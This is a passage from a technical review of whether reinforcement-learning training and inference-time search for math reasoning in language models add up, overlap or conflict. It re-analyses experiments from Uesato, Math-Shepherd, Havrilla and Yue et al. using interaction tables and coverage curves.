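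Training that doubles *p* therefore halves the best N. An experiment that uses the same N in every cell can be below the best N for the untrained policy and above it for the trained one, which would make the gains appear to overlap. The theory gives only orders of magnitude, so it cannot be used to predict the N at which this happens, but measuring accuracy at several values of N would reveal it.

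Training also changes ε, because the reward model then scores answers from a different distribution. If training increases each answer's probability by at most a factor of *R*, the mean squared error ε² grows by at most the same factor. An ideal RLVR tilt that raises the success rate from *p* to *p*′ has *R* = *p*′/*p*. In the worst case, ε² grows by exactly this factor, which cancels the benefit of the higher success rate in ε/√*p* and leaves the guarantee for search unchanged.

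Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argued that the finding that best-of-N is generally suboptimal depends on how one measures quality. They measured performance by win rate (the chance of beating a random answer from the original policy) rather than expected reward, and the reward model's error by how often it misjudges such pairs rather than by squared error. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the cautious rule of Huang and colleagues can do arbitrarily worse.

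When N is too large, selection still exploits the reward model's errors. Sriraman and Block prevent this by choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the sample, such as the best 16 of 256, so that drawing more answers no longer means selecting more extreme ones. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also found that soft best-of-N limits the damage, especially when the reward model is poor.

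The win-rate guarantee does not transfer easily to mathematics. Two correct answers have the same true reward, as do two wrong ones, but a reward model with finely graded scores still ranks one above the other. The pairwise measure counts each of these rankings as half an error. At least half of all random pairs are ties, whatever the probability *p* of a correct answer, so the measured error is at least 0.25 even for a reward model that always ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A bound that multiplies this error by N guarantees nothing. When answers are either right or wrong, the argument for best-of-N therefore depends on the squared-error analysis and on choosing N separately for each policy.

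## Experiments that cross training with search

Three papers from 2022 to 2024 reported all four cells needed to test these predictions. They used models that have since been replaced, and their accuracies are low by today's standards, but each tried several selectors on the same policies, which helps show what the interaction depends on.

### The starting policy

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K from two starting points. The "few-shot" policy was the pretrained model with five worked examples in its prompt, and the "fine-tuned" policy was the same model after supervised fine-tuning on human solutions. From each, they ran five rounds of expert iteration, using the version that keeps the solution scored highest by an outcome reward model (ORM). At test time, they compared greedy decoding with majority voting and ORM-weighted voting over 96 solutions.

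The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The last three columns give the combined error that each scale predicts from the other three cells.

| Training | Selector | Neither | Training only | Search only | Both | If points add | If error factors multiply | If log-odds add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot → expert iteration | Vote | 54.3 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 24.0 | 21.5 |
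| Few-shot → expert iteration | ORM | 54.3 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 16.1 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuned → expert iteration | Vote | 41.1 | 31.2 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 12.4 | 16.9 | 15.7 |
| Fine-tuned → expert iteration | ORM | 41.1 | 31.2 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| Few-shot → fine-tuned | Vote | 54.3 | 41.1 | 41.4 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| Few-shot → fine-tuned | ORM | 54.3 | 41.1 | 27.8 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 |

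Measured from the few-shot start, whether the gains with the ORM are additive depends on the scale. The combined error of 13.8% is 8.8 points higher than it would be if the percentage-point gains added, 2.3 points lower than if the error rates multiplied, and close to the log-odds prediction. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.4 points if the four cells are independent, so only the 8.8-point gap is well outside the noise.

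Starting from the fine-tuned policy, the gains overlap on all three scales. Expert iteration cuts greedy error by 9.9 points but cuts error after ORM selection by only 2.1, from 14.8% to 12.7%. The 7.8-point difference between these reductions is more than three standard errors. On the other two scales the difference is less than two standard errors, so the evidence there is weaker. One of the paper's tables lists 14.1% instead of 14.8% for the fine-tuned policy with a reward model, but that figure is for the process reward model (PRM), and using it would shrink the 2.1-point gain further.

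Two other kinds of training that started from the fine-tuned model gave similar results. When Uesato and colleagues filtered solutions by their final answers instead of using the ORM, greedy error fell by 6.1 points, but error after ORM selection fell by only 0.6. When they used a PRM for both training and selection, the reductions were 6.7 and 1.2 points. Both combinations fall 5.5 points short of additivity and also miss the predictions of the other two scales. They are not independent confirmations, because both rely on the same measurement of greedy error before the additional training.

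After expert iteration, the two starting policies have almost the same error rates. The policy that began as few-shot has errors of 31.5% without search and 13.8% with the ORM, and the one that began fine-tuned has 31.2% and 12.7%. Before expert iteration, their error rates with the ORM were much further apart, at 27.8% for the few-shot policy and 14.8% for the fine-tuned one. Supervised fine-tuning had already produced most of the improvement that expert iteration would otherwise have brought to the results with search.

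The last two rows of the table treat supervised fine-tuning as the training under study. With voting, the combination beats the prediction on every scale, by 5.9 points on the additive one. With the ORM, the gains add almost exactly in percentage points and reinforce each other on the other two scales. Interactions in percentage points can be summed across successive stages of training. With voting, going from few-shot to fine-tuned contributes +5.9 and going on to expert iteration contributes −5.4, for a total of +0.5. The sign of the result therefore depends on which of these policies the experimenter calls "untrained".

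Sampling may explain part of the early reinforcement. A single few-shot answer sampled at a temperature of 1.0 was wrong 77.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a greedy answer. Because the vote used these less accurate samples, fine-tuning would have helped it more than it helped greedy decoding if it made sampled answers much more reliable. The gap between sampled and greedy answers also affects the ORM's measured gain on the few-shot policy, which is 49.9 points over a sampled answer and 26.5 over a greedy one.

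The reward model also differed between the comparisons. From the few-shot start, Uesato and colleagues retrained it after every round of expert iteration, so it stayed up to date with the policy. From the fine-tuned start, they kept it fixed during expert iteration because retraining had made no significant difference in preliminary runs. This difference could explain some of the contrast between the two starts, but not all of it, because majority voting uses no reward model and still shows the contrast, with an interaction of −0.2 from the few-shot start and −5.4 from the fine-tuned one.

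Another flaw in the experiment probably made the measured overlap slightly smaller. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of expert iteration and kept the policy with the lowest test error under search, rather than choosing the round on separate problems. Given the noise in a single error rate, this favors the cell that combines training and search by up to about one point.

Expert iteration distilled only part of the benefit of search into the policy. If the fine-tuned policy had learned to reproduce the ORM's choice among 96 solutions in one attempt, its greedy error would have fallen from 41.1% to about 14.8%. Instead, it fell to 31.2%, less than two fifths of the way. This left much room for search after training, which cut the trained policy's error by 18.5 points. But most of that reduction only brought the trained policy to the accuracy that search on the untrained policy had already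 reached.

### The selector and the difficulty of the problems

Wang, Li and colleagues crossed training with five selectors on two benchmarks. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on an enlarged set of mathematics problems, then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their PRM, Math-Shepherd, gave a reward after every step of a solution. At test time, the selectors chose among 256 solutions.

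| Selector | GSM8K before PPO | GSM8K after PPO | Interaction | MATH before PPO | MATH after PPO | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 77.9% | 84.1% | | 28.6% | 33.0% | |
| Majority vote | 83.9% | 87.4% | −2.7 | 35.1% | 42.3% | +2.8 |
| ORM | 86.2% | 87.6% | −4.8 | 36.4% | 41.3% | +0.5 |
| ORM-weighted vote | 86.6% | 89.0% | −3.8 | 38.0% | 43.1% | +0.7 |
| PRM | 87.1% | 88.4% | −4.9 | 37.3% | 41.1% | −0.6 |
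| PRM-weighted vote | 86.3% | 89.1% | −3.4 | 38.3% | 43.5% | +0.8 |

On GSM8K, the gains from training and search overlap whichever selector is used. Adding the separate gains from PPO and PRM selection predicts 93.3%, but the combination reached 88.4%. The limited room for improvement at high accuracy does not fully explain this shortfall, because the other two scales allow for it and still predict 90.7% and 91.0%. Without pairing, the interaction is about 2.5 standard errors from zero in percentage points and a little under two on the other scales.

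On MATH, the gains from the PRM and PPO are close to additive on all three scales. The predicted accuracy for the combination is 41.7% from adding points, 41.2% from multiplying error rates and 42.2% from log-odds, and the measured accuracy is 41.1%. With majority voting, the three predictions lie between 39.1% and 39.9%, but the combination reached 42.3%. The gains seem to reinforce each other here, but 500 problems are too few to establish this, because the standard error of the interaction without pairing is about three points, as large as the effect.

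The MATH comparison also mixes two sets of problems. Wang, Li and colleagues measured greedy accuracy on all 5,000 test problems but applied the selectors only to the 500 in MATH500. This is less of a problem in percentage points, because the interaction compares two training gains, each measured on a single set. If both policies scored three points higher on MATH500 than on the full set, with or without search, the difference would cancel. The mismatch would distort the interaction only if PPO improved greedy accuracy by a different amount on the 500 problems than on the full 5,000. In the error-rate and log-odds results, even a uniform three-point difference would not generally cancel.

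Greedy accuracy on the smaller set is some cause for concern. *AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the Math-Shepherd policy after PPO and found a single-answer accuracy of 28.6% on MATH500, compared with the 33.0% originally reported on the full set. The 4.4-point difference equals PPO's entire greedy gain on MATH. Prompts and settings may explain it, and the policy before PPO might also score lower under the same conditions. Even so, filling an empty cell with a number from another paper would be risky.

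Wang, Li and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning and verification are "complementary", citing PPO's 7.2-point improvement in MATH accuracy under majority voting, compared with 4.4 points under greedy decoding. Comparing PPO's gains with and without search is the right way to test for an interaction, but they chose the most favorable of ten such comparisons. PPO's gain on MATH was only 3.8 points with the PRM, and its gain on GSM8K fell from 6.2 points without search to between 1.3 and 3.5 with it. "Complementary" fits better in the weaker sense that training and search together beat either one alone in all ten comparisons, which is what a developer who can use both would want to know.

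The more accurate the selector was before training, the less training tended to add. In this experiment, PPO added more under plain voting than under the PRM on both benchmarks. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, expert iteration starting from the fine-tuned model reduced error by 4.5 points under voting and 2.1 under the ORM. *ReFT* (2024) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, using 100 solutions per problem. The policy trained with reinforcement learning led by 8.6 points on average with voting, but by just over three with a reward model. One plausible reason is that a good reward model already selects many correct answers that are too rare to win a vote, so making those answers more common through training adds little on those problems.

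### A reward model older than the policy

On MATH, the reward models lost their advantage over majority voting after PPO. The PRM was 2.2 points ahead before PPO and 1.2 points behind afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues suggested that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. They had trained it once, on solutions sampled before any PPO, and used it unchanged in all cells.

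Some of their other results fit this explanation. A small reward model did worse than voting when it judged solutions from a larger policy. Their 7-billion-parameter reward models also became less accurate as the number of candidates grew, while the 70-billion-parameter ones kept improving. A reward model that judges 256 candidates from one policy poorly could well do worse on candidates from a better policy. On GSM8K, however, the PRM remained one point ahead of voting after PPO, so the reversal occurred on only one of the two benchmarks.

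Another possible explanation is that the policy learned to exploit the PRM's errors. PPO rewarded steps that the PRM scored highly, so the wrong solutions that remain after training should include many that the PRM overrates. The ORM offers a way to test this, since it did not supply the reward. If the policy had exploited only flaws specific to the PRM, the ORM should have kept its lead over voting. Yet on MATH it went from 1.3 points ahead to 1.0 behind, and on GSM8K its lead shrank from 2.3 points to 0.2. Most of the decline can therefore be explained without exploitation of flaws specific to the PRM. The test is imperfect because the two reward models shared a base model and a pool of training solutions, so they may have some of the same flaws.

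Alternatively, PPO may have made correct answers more common, which helps a vote directly, while the reward models kept making roughly the same mistakes. Retraining the PRM on solutions from the policy after PPO and repeating the comparison would separate these explanations. Wang, Li and colleagues left repeated rounds of reinforcement learning to future work.

Later evidence suggests that the selector was limiting the trained policy's accuracy. Jin and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem from the same policy and used weighted voting with several PRMs. Accuracy on MATH500 was 42.2% with Math-Shepherd's own PRM and 46.6% with the one they built on a newer, stronger model. The trained policy was therefore producing correct answers that the old PRM failed to pick. This does not show how the interaction would change, because the better PRM would probably also have picked more correct answers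 from the policy before PPO.

### A reward model fitted to the trained policy

In the third complete experiment, the selector had the opposite bias. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of further training for Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions. Each policy generated 96 solutions per problem at test time. The same kind of ORM ranked the solutions of every policy, but it was trained on samples from the policies that had gone through expert iteration, so it should favor those policies if it favors any.

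The table shows how many points each kind of training added over the fine-tuned model under each selector, or method of choosing an answer. "Sparse" PPO rewards only the final answer, while "dense" PPO also rewards intermediate steps that match a reference solution. "Return-conditioned" training trains the policy on steps labeled good or bad, then asks it for good ones at test time. An interaction is the gain from training under a selector minus the gain from the same training under greedy decoding.

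| Training | 7B: greedy | 7B: vote | 7B: ORM | 13B: greedy | 13B: vote | 13B: ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | +7 | +8 | +10 | +5 | +6 | +3 |
| Sparse PPO | +3 | +2 | +4 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| Sparse PPO with ORM reward | +5 | +4 | +5 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| Dense PPO | +2 | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| Return-conditioned | +4 | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 | +1 |

Under majority voting, which the ORM's bias cannot affect, the gains are close to additive for both model sizes. Expert iteration has an interaction of +1 at both sizes, and the other interactions lie between 0 and −2. Havrilla and colleagues rounded accuracies to whole percentage points, so rounding alone could shift an interaction by up to two points. The sampling error, calculated without pairing, is more than two points.

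With the ORM, the 7-billion-parameter model shows an interaction of +3 after expert iteration. The selector's bias would be expected to help in this case, so the result is weak evidence that training and search truly reinforce each other. The larger model shows −2 despite the same bias. Its fine-tuned version already reached 68% with the ORM, compared with 54% for the smaller model, so there was less room for further training to improve the result.

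For the larger model, dense PPO raised greedy accuracy from 48% to 50% but lowered accuracy with the ORM from 68% to 65%. If the drop is real, the interaction is negative on every scale, and a developer who planned to use search would have done better to skip this training. The evidence is weak, because the drop is about 1.6 standard errors without pairing and the ORM had been trained on a different policy's solutions. Havrilla and colleagues wrote that PPO guided by an ORM brought similar improvements under every selector. Their figures support this for the smaller model, but for the larger one accuracy with the ORM fell by a point.

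Across the three experiments, the gains from voting seem to overlap more with those from reinforcement learning or expert iteration when the starting policy is already fairly accurate. For the kind of training with the best greedy result in each study, the interaction was +2.8 points from a starting greedy accuracy of 28.6%, +1 from 41%, −0.2 from 45.7%, +1 from 48%, −5.4 from 58.9% and −2.7 from 77.9%. Simple models of sampling predict this direction, but six results from different models, most of them within noise of zero, are not enough to locate a threshold.

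### Stronger models since 2025

Newer models start with much higher accuracy. Before training, the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that Jin and colleagues used solved 72.0% of MATH500 with one answer, two and a half times the 2023 Mistral model's accuracy on the full MATH test set. To keep the PRM from becoming outdated, they trained it alongside the policy. In each round, the PRM learns to distinguish steps in a store of correct solutions from steps that the current policy writes. The policy then trains on a mixture of the PRM's scores and an automatic check of the final answer. At test time, the trained PRM serves as the selector.

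Training raised accuracy from 40.8% to 55.3%, averaged over AIME 2024, 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and MATH500. Weighted voting over 64 solutions then raised it to 61.3%. Jin and colleagues describe this combination of training and voting as 11% better than the untrained model with Math-Shepherd's PRM. If this means percentage points, the untrained model with search reached about 50.3%. Search then added about 9.5 points before training and 6.0 after it, so the combined gain was about 3.5 points less than the sum of the separate gains (an interaction of −3.5).

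This estimate uses a weaker selector for the untrained policy than for the trained one. Averaged over four policies, the new PRM beat Math-Shepherd's by 2.4%. If that is also in percentage points and applies to the untrained model, the interaction becomes −5.9. If the 11% was a relative improvement, the overlap is larger with or without this adjustment. The interaction is negative on every reading, but the estimate is noisy. AIME's 30 problems count for a third of the average, so the interaction's standard error is around six points without pairing or repeated runs. On AIME, search after training added 3.3 points, or one problem.

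The trained policy with search had the best average score of all the combinations Jin and colleagues tested. They write that reward learning, training and search reinforce each other in their system, but their figures contain no evidence that training made search more valuable. They also trained the same starting model with a competing method, PRIME, which derives its rewards from the probabilities that two models assign to each token. Search with PRIME's own reward model added 5.4 points to that policy, close to the 6.0 points it added in their own system. Their method's lead over PRIME was therefore almost the same without search (5.1 points) as with it (5.7 points).

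*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) measured the effect of GRPO with greedy decoding and with 64 attempts judged by an exact checker. GRPO on a curated set of problems raised greedy accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8%, while one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning did not improve it. With 64 attempts, the model before training solved 98.0% of problems, and the GRPO-trained versions solved 95.7% to 96.7%.

Adding the separate gains would predict an accuracy of 108.5%, so overlap in percentage points was inevitable. The error-rate scale, which avoids this problem, predicts that about 1.4% of problems would remain unsolved, but the actual figure was 3.3% to 4.3%. However, the results for 64 attempts come from only the first 100 test problems, while the greedy results come from a larger set. On 100 problems, the gap between the untrained and trained policies is about one or two problems, which *Is it RL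 or Data?* treats as within the uncertainty. The result supports overlap with an exact checker but not the stronger conclusion that training made search worse. It also does not show what a vote or a reward model would have achieved.

### What a missing cell hides

Some papers study both training and search in depth without crossing them. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) designed a reward model for use in both. It scores each step by how much the step changes another policy's chance of finishing the problem correctly. If that chance rises from 30% to 50%, the step scores +0.2, even if the solution later goes wrong. They called the other policy the "prover" and found that it should be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so the scores stay near zero.

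They tested search on Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Step-level search with the new reward model was over eight percentage points more accurate on MATH than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. They started reinforcement learning from the two smaller models after rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Training with the new reward improved single-answer accuracy by 11 and 15 points, over seven points more than the same training with a reward for the final answer alone. They do not report how accurate the trained policies were when the reward model also guided their search, so the results don't show whether the gains from training and search add, overlap or conflict.

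Setlur and colleagues do report coverage after training, which is the accuracy of search with an exact checker. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training with only the final-answer reward raised single-answer accuracy, but with 64 or more attempts the trained policy solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned policy. Because the effect of training changes from positive to negative, its interaction with exact-checker search is negative on every scale. The policy trained with the step-level reward had over seven points more coverage than the one trained with only the final-answer reward at every number of attempts up to 128. They attribute the difference to exploration. A final-answer reward discourages every step of a wrong solution, whereas the step-level reward still encourages the steps that made progress, which keeps more approaches in use. The kind of reward used in training can thus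 affect how much search can still add, even when the starting policy is the same.

They also tested the trained policy on problems that the fine-tuned policy had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and it solved a substantial number of them in 16 or 32 attempts. This shows that training can make some problems solvable by search. But the test is a one-sided measure of the interaction, because it includes only problems on which the fine-tuned policy with search had failed. Problems that the fine-tuned policy solved and the trained one missed would count in the other direction. The policy trained on final answers alone must have missed some problems that the fine-tuned policy solved, since its coverage was lower.

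In their experiments, the provers became weaker than the policy within a few updates, yet a fixed reward model based on them continued to improve training. As the policy changes, a reward model might therefore remain useful for longer than the Math-Shepherd results suggest. But guiding training is easier than picking the best of many finished solutions, because errors can average out over thousands of updates, while in best-of-N a single overrated solution is enough to produce a wrong answer.

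*rePIRL* (2026), a more recent paper, also measures the effects of training and search separately. It trains a PRM and tests it in two experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. In one, the PRM supplies the only reward for training the model on MATH, with results comparable to those from rewarding correct final answers. In the other, the PRM ranks solutions that the model generated before that training. Both are sensible tests of the PRM, but neither measures how well it would rank solutions from a policy trained on its scores. Overlap is most likely in that case, because training has already moved the policy toward solutions that the PRM scores highly.

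The complete experiments show that estimating a missing combined result from the other three cells can be badly wrong. For the fine-tuned policy of Uesato and colleagues, those three cells would suggest a combined error between 4.9% and 11.2%, depending on the scale, but the measured error was 12.7%. For the larger Llama-2 model of Havrilla and colleagues, dense PPO alone gained two points and ORM selection alone gained 20. Adding the gains on any of the three scales would predict that using both beats selection alone, but using both was three points less accurate.

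## Does training leave less for search to find?

Measuring coverage avoids missing cells. Researchers draw many answers per problem from a model before and after reinforcement learning and check them all against the answer key. This fills all four cells for every number of answers N up to the total drawn. It also removes the need for a reward model, which could be out of date or better suited to one policy. But coverage gives only the accuracy that a perfect selector would reach.

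If the trained model has higher coverage at N = 1 but the two coverage curves converge as N grows, the gains from training and search overlap. If the curves cross, the interaction between training and search is negative on every scale. A crossing also implies that training lowered the model's success rate on some problems, because raising it on every problem would raise coverage at every N.

### Estimating coverage from a fixed sample

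Drawing only eight answers per problem gives a noisy estimate of coverage with eight answers. Researchers therefore usually draw a larger number of answers M, count the correct ones *c*, and calculate the chance that a random N of the M would include at least one correct answer:

coverage = 1 − C(M − *c*, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the share of N-answer subsets that contain only wrong answers. Any N of the M independent answers are a fair sample of N answers, so averaging over all subsets gives an unbiased estimate. Putting the observed success rate *c*/M into 1 − (1 − *p*)^N would underestimate coverage. With one correct answer among 128, for example, the unbiased estimate is 6.25% for N = 8 and 100% for N = 128, while the simpler formula gives 6.1% and 63%.

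When N equals M, there is only one subset, so the estimator no longer averages over subsets. A problem then counts as fully solved if at least one of the M answers is right. For example, a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 63% chance of counting as solved with 256 answers. A coverage curve is therefore noisiest at its right-hand end, which is also where a crossing shows most clearly.

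### Where the curves cross

In 2024, Shao and colleagues found an early sign of overlap when they compared their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Training raised majority-vote accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH, but not coverage. They concluded that it had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its underlying ability. They suspected this was partly because they had trained only on questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage.

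Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the pattern much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through RLVR without supervised fine-tuning first. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematics version of the smallest, and Llama-3.1-8B. They used six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. They drew 128 answers per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on AIME, with the same temperature and prompt for both versions.

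The trained models scored higher when each model gave one answer per problem (N = 1), but the untrained models overtook them once N reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at N = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two models from stronger training recipes, led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at N = 1 but lost their leads as N grew.

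Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others. The table shows their results for GRPO at three points in training, with the interaction calculated from the four cells.

| Policy | One answer | Coverage with 256 answers | Gain from search | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 | |
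| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 43.2 | −15.7 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 39.5 | −19.4 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 35.6 | −23.3 |

After 150 training steps, measured coverage was 68.3%, lower than predicted by adding the separate gains (84.0%), multiplying the error rates (74.2%) or adding log-odds (86.8%). The last two methods account for the ceiling at 100%, so the ceiling does not explain this overlap. Such a result arises when training helps mainly on problems that 256 attempts would have solved anyway.

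The evidence for a crossing is weaker early in training and stronger later. After 150 steps of GRPO, coverage was 0.8 points below the untrained model's, well within the noise. After 450 steps it was 5.2 points below, about three standard errors if the usual rule of thumb for paired comparisons holds. Of five other algorithms, PPO and two more finished slightly above the untrained model on the Omni-MATH test problems, with coverage of 69.2% to 69.7%. On MATH500, all six algorithms, including GRPO after 150 steps, finished slightly above it. PPO still shows the overlap clearly, adding 16.6 points to single-answer accuracy but only 0.1 points to coverage.

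### Is the model choosing among answers it already had?

Yue and colleagues interpret the crossing as concentration, meaning that RLVR raises the probability of some solutions that the untrained model could already produce and lowers the probability of others that some problems need. Their histogram of success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva fits this interpretation. Training moved many problems toward a success rate of 100% and left fewer at 10% or 20%, but it also increased the number at exactly zero.

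On AIME 2024, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Losing four problems and gaining none suggests that training left less for search to find, but it is not conclusive. If losses and gains were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight.

Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is based on how improbable a text is under a model, averaged per token. They took 16 of the trained model's solutions to each of two AIME problems and calculated their perplexity under the untrained model. The values matched the lower part of the range for the untrained model's own solutions, so the untrained model would also be likely to write solutions like these. Two problems are limited evidence for the broader claim that all of the trained model's reasoning already existed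 in the untrained one.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by studying a model's internal activity. It finds that RLVR improves behavior by changing the distribution of outputs, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same. This supports the idea of concentration but does not measure how much training reduces coverage.

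Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, from 0.6 to 0.9 on the AMC problems, until its outputs matched the untrained model's in entropy, a measure of how varied they are. Coverage improved slightly but remained below the untrained model's. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy left single-answer accuracy about the same but considerably reduced coverage with 128 answers.

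Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight improved coverage a little. However, each step took more compute, so Yue and colleagues could run only 220, and the model was still improving when they stopped. Shorter training also reduces coverage less, so the extra answers may not explain the whole improvement.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows that two coverage curves can cross at most as many times as there are sign changes in the shift that training causes in the distribution of success rates. The histogram shows why one crossing is typical. Training raises the share of problems with success rates below a level close to zero, because more problems become unsolvable, but lowers the share below higher levels, because many problems become easy. The change in share switches sign once, so the curves can cross at most once. The trained model leads at first because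 the easier problems dominate the average, and it falls behind when only the hardest ones remain unsolved.

### How many successes are lucky guesses?

Right answers reached by wrong reasoning inflate coverage more as N grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one 0.8% of the time with eight guesses and 64% with 1,024. Models do not guess uniformly, but the calculation shows why one success in a thousand attempts may be weak evidence of ability.

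Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such successes account for the crossing. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator but counts a correct answer only if its reasoning is also accurate and complete. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each answer's reasoning several times, and they reported results under three rules, which required one, a majority or all of the verdicts to be favorable.

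They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, using up to 1,024 answers per problem. With ordinary coverage, the untrained model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every N on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The difference was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the model's pretraining data. But the stricter measure showed no benefit from training on Minerva, and little on MATH500 and AMC, because the untrained model soon found correct solutions to those two sets too.

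Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked the models' reasoning by hand. On GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, the untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems whose answers the model could guess without reasoning, and the coverage curves for the other 18 showed a similar trend. They then checked the hardest problems that each model solved. The untrained model had a sound solution to five of six (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model to four of six.

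These findings need not contradict each other. The hand checks on AIME covered a 7-billion-parameter model trained on fairly easy problems, while Wen and colleagues studied a larger model with a much stronger training recipe. An automatic judge can also make mistakes, which matter at large N because one wrongly approved chain is enough to count a problem as solved. Requiring every verdict to be favorable reduces that risk but may reject sound solutions that skip steps.

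Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect training to improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, GRPO rewards it more on average, even though it checks only answers. Suppose that 30% of a model's chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.34 and its standard deviation 0.47, so sound chains get an average score of about +1.2 and unsound ones about −0.5. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common on problems where the model already produces some of it. Coverage at large N measures whether rare sound solutions to other problems survive, and the argument does not guarantee that they do.

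Even if guesses explain the whole crossing, the gains from training and search may not be additive. They would be additive only if the trained model's lead stayed the same size as N grew.

### More samples or more temperatures?

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B, a version given further reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. Drawing up to 128 answers at one temperature narrowed Polaris's lead but did not remove it. When they sampled Qwen3-4B at temperatures from 0 to 1.4 and pooled the answers, the two models solved the same number of problems. Each failed on three, and two of those were the same.

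The comparison was uneven because Qwen3-4B was sampled at many temperatures and Polaris at only one. Unlike the purely pretrained models that Yue and colleagues used, Qwen3-4B also already had a "thinking" mode for long reasoning, which Wu and colleagues used for both models. The result therefore shows that a wider search can match the coverage of further training, but not what the same search would have added to Polaris.

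They studied temperature more closely in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each problem, they drew 1,024 answers at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one at zero. The table compares coverage at a temperature of 0.6 with coverage from all temperatures combined.

| Model | AIME 2025, one temperature | AIME 2025, all | MATH500, one temperature | MATH500, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
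| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0% | 36.7% | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0% | 73.3% | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 66.7% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

Pooling the temperatures also means drawing about 12 times as many answers, which would be expected to bring some improvement by itself. Wu and colleagues therefore drew 13,312 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B at a single temperature of 0.7. This produced correct answers to some additional AIME 2025 problems, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning and found all of those solutions invalid. The extra coverage from several temperatures thus seems to come from variety and not just quantity. The invalid solutions also support Wen and colleagues' warning about guesses at large N.

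Some of the apparent differences between temperatures are probably due to chance. One AIME problem had two correct solutions in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would still produce no correct solutions about 14% of the time. With 30 problems and 12 temperatures, several such differences would appear even if temperature had no effect.

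The main lesson about additivity is that an untrained model's coverage depends on how one samples from it. If it is sampled at only one temperature, training can appear to solve problems that search could not, even though search at another temperature would have solved them. Average accuracy does not reveal this, because it was nearly the same at every temperature.

### When training raises coverage

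Training can also increase coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than the untrained model at every N. This is less surprising than an increase from reinforcement learning would be, because the solutions came from another model.

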